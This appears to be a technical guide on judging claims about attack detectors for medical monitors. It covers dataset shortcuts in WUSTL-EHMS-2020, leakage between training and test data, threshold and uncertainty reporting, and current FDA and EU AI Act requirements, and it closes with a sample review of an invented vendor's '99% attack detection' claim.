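WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is a public dataset for testing programs that detect attacks on medical devices. Its creators attached sensors to a patient and sent the readings through a gateway and a small test network to a server. Each sample combines vital signs with details of the network traffic. According to *On the Performance of Cyber-Biomedical Features for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare 5.0* (2025), 2,046 of the 16,318 samples (12.5%) are attacks. A program that labelled every sample normal would therefore be 87.5% accurate.

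Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 70% of the samples and tested it on the rest. They then removed groups of inputs and repeated the test. The macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal samples.

| Inputs | Attacks caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including device identifiers | 100% | 1.000 |
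| No identifiers | 55.4% | 0.838 |
| No identifiers or connection flags | 49.4% | 0.808 |
| No identifiers, flags or packet counter | 47.1% | 0.796 |
| Network data only, without identifiers or flags | 46.2% | 0.788 |
| Vital signs only | 64.8% | 0.734 |

The identifiers were mainly the addresses and ports of the machines that sent the data. The sender's hardware address alone accounted for 59% of the total importance of the inputs. The classifier had largely learned which machine sent the attacks, and without that information it missed about half of them. Connection flags, which mark events such as the start of a connection, made much less difference.

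An unfamiliar address can be a sign of an intruder, but a hospital can check addresses against a list of its own devices without a learned model. An attacker who had taken over a genuine monitor would also send false readings from the expected address.

The packet counter also revealed which samples came from attacks. All the data came from one session, and the random split put samples from the same attack periods in both training and test. Because the counter rose steadily, its value showed whether a sample fell within one of those periods. Removing the counter lowered the AUPRC, a summary of the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false warnings, from 0.790 to 0.734.

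A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Vital signs alone caught more attacks than vital signs combined with network data, but they also produced more false alarms. With attacks making up 12.5% of the samples, the published scores imply that the version with only vital signs wrongly flagged about 10% of normal samples, while the version with both kinds of data, but no identifiers or flags, wrongly flagged about 0.3%.

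Ugwuabonyi and Perkins's audit is a good reason to ask any vendor for a full list of inputs and a second test without the inputs that could identify a device, a patient or a time. The audit does not prove that every near-perfect result on this dataset is wrong, because they did not reproduce the settings of earlier studies.

### Questions to ask about a test

| Question | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
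| Did any patient contribute data to both training and test? | The model recognises patients it has seen before |
| Did the attacker know the defence and adapt to it? | The defence works only against people who don't know about it |
| Did testers compare each altered window with its own original? | The score reflects differences between patients or times |
| Did testers fix the threshold before seeing the test results? | The threshold happens to suit this particular test |
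| Did the test include genuine emergencies and sensor faults? | The detector flags anything unusual |
| Are there results per bed per day, with their uncertainty? | A small percentage hides an unmanageable number of warnings, or a precise figure rests on a few patients |

Splitting windows at random is a common way for the same patient's data to end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose ten-second windows start every five seconds, so that each shares half its data with the next. If a random 70% of them go into the training set, the chance that a test window has at least one neighbour there is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A model can then do well on the test by memorising near-copies of the test windows in the training set.

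Splitting the data by recording is better, but it may still put the same patient in both the training and test sets. The PhysioNet competition data can include up to three alarms of each type from one patient and have no patient identifiers, so Ugwuabonyi and Perkins could keep the two sets from sharing recordings but could not ensure that they shared no patients. The strongest evidence comes from testing on patients at a hospital that supplied no training data.

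An average detection rate can also understate how often an attacker who adapts could succeed. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered windows, and an attacker with a copy of it can try 34 versions of an alteration before using one. If the detector's errors were independent, at least one version would get through in 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%, of cases. Real errors would be less independent, so the figure would probably be lower. Testers should still report how often the best of several attempts succeeds, how long the attacker had, and what the attacker knew.

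Comparing altered windows with their originals takes little extra work, because the tester needed the originals to make the alterations. In the ICU benchmark, this comparison lowered detection scores only slightly, but the effect could be much larger if the attacks and the normal data came from different patients.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained each detector five times from different random starting points and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of recordings. For one neural network, the share of normal test windows flagged averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Its AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold, had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A published AUPRC can therefore look stable even when the number of warnings on a ward would vary widely.

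Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score can produce a useless detector. For the simple check that compared the ECG with the PPG, the threshold chosen this way flagged every window. Because 54% of the windows in this test were altered, flagging all of them gives an F1 score of about 0.70. It would be safer to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first, set the threshold on separate normal data, and not change it afterwards.

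The standard for success should also be set before the study begins. The study plan for Bayesian Health's sepsis model set a sensitivity target in advance, so readers know that the model missed it.

A reviewer should ask for separate results on emergencies and faults, because the overall score may barely change when these cases are added to the normal data. At its chosen threshold, the isolation forest flagged 25% of normal windows and 47% of windows with artefacts or false monitor alarms. Yet counting the artefact and false-alarm windows as normal lowered its AUPRC only from 0.901 to 0.872. Similarly, the classifier meant to distinguish attacks, faults and emergencies had a high F1 score even though it failed to recognise emergencies.

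Uncertainty estimates should reflect the number of patients, or at least recordings, rather than the number of windows. Across five training runs, the isolation forest's AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.004. When Ugwuabonyi and Perkins resampled the 100 test recordings 1,000 times, the 95% interval ran from 0.886 to 0.916. Retraining shows how much chance in training affects the model, but not how much the results might differ for another group of patients.

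The uncertainty is much larger for rarer conditions. The isolation forest's AUROC for ranking artefacts as more suspicious than normal windows was 0.661, with an interval from 0.502 to 0.833, so it could confuse artefacts with tampering very little or a great deal. Converting the false-alarm rate into warnings per bed per day shows whether staff could cope.

### Hard cases from real patients

Most robustness tests alter clean recordings. Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) that adding small changes to medical signals usually produces unrealistic data. A model that copes with those changes may therefore still fail on natural adversarial examples, which are real, unaltered recordings that are difficult to classify, perhaps because the patient has an unusual heart rhythm or a sensor is loose.

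Finding such recordings normally requires experts to label a large collection. Pugh and colleagues used clinicians' rules of thumb instead. One rule might give an alarm high priority if a patient over 60 has had a heart rate above 120 for more than a minute. Each rule assigns a recording a label or none, and a program combines the results into a single label with a level of confidence. Before combining the labels, the researchers removed rules that tended to give the same ones, because near-duplicates would make a label seem better supported than it was.

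The program's confidence was often too high, so the researchers calculated a range for it. This range depended partly on how many rules had voted, because agreement between two rules is weaker evidence than agreement among ten. The researchers treated the recordings with the lowest lower bounds as the hardest, and built a series of datasets, each with more of these recordings than the last.

The researchers tested the method on nine datasets, including five sets of clinical alarms from a Children's Hospital of Philadelphia project that labelled 551 hours of data. The rule-based labels became less accurate from one dataset to the next, as they intended.

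This makes a model's results hard to interpret. As the cases get harder, a good model should disagree with the labels more often because more of the labels are wrong, but a poor model would also disagree more often because it makes more mistakes. A reviewer therefore can't tell from falling agreement which kind of model a hospital has, and should ask for experts to label at least the hardest dataset. Pugh and colleagues present their method as an early check that needs few resources and complements a study with expert labels.

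Hard cases from real patients are most useful for measuring a tampering detector's false warnings. They contain the odd rhythms and poor signals that a detector might mistake for an attack, and that tests on clean recordings leave out. They don't show how often the detector would catch a replay, because nobody has tampered with them. A tester can measure both by running the detector on the hardest recordings, then on altered copies.

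The objection that altered signals are unrealistic is weaker for tampering than for accidental errors, because an attacker does not need to imitate natural errors. In the 2019 study by Han and colleagues, doctors also judged nearly all of the smoothly altered ECGs to belong to the same class as the originals.

### What US regulators require

In December 2022, the US Congress made security a legal requirement for new connected devices by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The section covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security and must list the device's software components. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission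 Deficiencies* (2026) notes that failing to comply is a prohibited act under the same law.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued in February, recommends how to meet these duties and what evidence to submit. It replaced the June 2025 version. According to MedDeviceGuide, the main change was to update references to the FDA's quality rules, so a vendor who cites the older version is out of date but has probably not missed a new security test.

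The FDA discusses attacks on learned models more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which is labeled "not for implementation". The draft lists "model evasion", in which an attacker creates or modifies inputs to make a model give a wrong answer. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs, and asks manufacturers to explain any resulting loss of accuracy.

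The draft calls for at least two kinds of security test: fuzz testing, which sends the device malformed inputs such as letters where a heart rate should be, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. These tests may not cover the attacks that matter most for alarms. A replayed heartbeat is well formed, so fuzz testing may miss it. A penetration test can show that someone could reach the readings without showing which alarms would then change.

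The draft's advice on ordinary performance testing is more useful to a reviewer. The FDA asks manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, generally to use different hospitals for testing and development, and to set success criteria in advance. It also asks them to report confidence intervals for all performance estimates and any differences between the model tested and the model sold.

One of its warnings closely matches the WUSTL-EHMS audit. If all the patients with a disease were imaged on the same instrument, a model may learn to recognise the instrument, and it will still appear accurate if the test data have the same flaw.

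### What the European Union requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most medical devices that use AI will count as high-risk, because the category covers devices that an outside body must assess under the device rules.

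These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to two dates. They will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, to AI systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices or other regulated products. Systems that are high-risk because of their use in areas the Act lists separately are covered earlier, from 2 December 2027. A vendor or hospital planning around the 2027 date for a medical device has probably taken it from the wrong category.

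A device on the market before the new duties start to apply to it will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Because equipment can stay in use for 15 or 20 years, many alarm models could remain outside the rules for a long time. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may matter to public hospitals.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only adds convenience or efficiency is less likely to count as high-risk. Taylor Wessing notes that such software still counts if its failure would endanger health. A vendor might describe an alarm filter as a convenience because it makes a ward quieter, but a failed filter could silence a true alarm.

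The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit AI Act duties that duplicate those in the device rules, and it has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. In December 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would simplify the rules for AI devices and set minimum technical cybersecurity requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). This is not yet law because the governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

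None of these US or EU rules specifically requires a manufacturer to alter physiological signals and count the alarms that appear or disappear. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, because it will require measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. In its draft, the FDA asks for evidence that a model can handle "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", which a reviewer could interpret as including tampering. Regulators can also ask for more evidence about a particular device, and future technical standards may be more specific.

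Clearance or certification therefore does not show that a product has passed such a test. Elnawawy and colleagues found that most manufacturers of 20 authorised devices gave no adequate account of their security assessment, which is another reason to ask for the test results.

### A specimen assessment

Suppose an invented company sells a learned tampering detector for ICU monitors and advertises "99% attack detection". Its technical summary describes a test on 20,000 altered ten-second windows from 40 patients, with windows divided at random between training and testing. The product has FDA clearance. A reviewer might record the gaps like this:

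| Missing information | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | A detector that flagged 99% of all windows at random would also catch 99% of attacks. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 173 false warnings per bed per day, with a decision every five seconds. |
| Results for each type of attack | If 200 of the 20,000 alterations were replays, the detector could have missed them all and still scored 99%. |
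| Results for new patients | The random split probably put every patient in both training and test. |
| Uncertainty | Even if the detector had worked perfectly for 40 new patients, it might still fail for up to about 7% of patients (the upper limit at 95% confidence). |
| List of inputs | The detector may have learned which machine produced the altered data. |
| The attacker's knowledge | The company may have tested only alterations that it had chosen in advance. |
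| Emergencies and sensor faults | The detector may flag cardiac arrests and loose leads as attacks. |
| Effect on alarms | The missed 1% could include most of the alterations that suppress an alarm. |

The reviewer's conclusion could be brief:

"The company has shown that its detector recognises the company's own alterations, probably in patients whose data the detector was trained on. We can't estimate from this, or from FDA clearance, how many attacks it would catch on our wards or how many false warnings it would raise. We should ask for a new test on recordings from another hospital, with the threshold fixed in advance and an independent tester who has a copy of the detector. Until we have the results, we could trial the detector silently, but it should not control any alarm."
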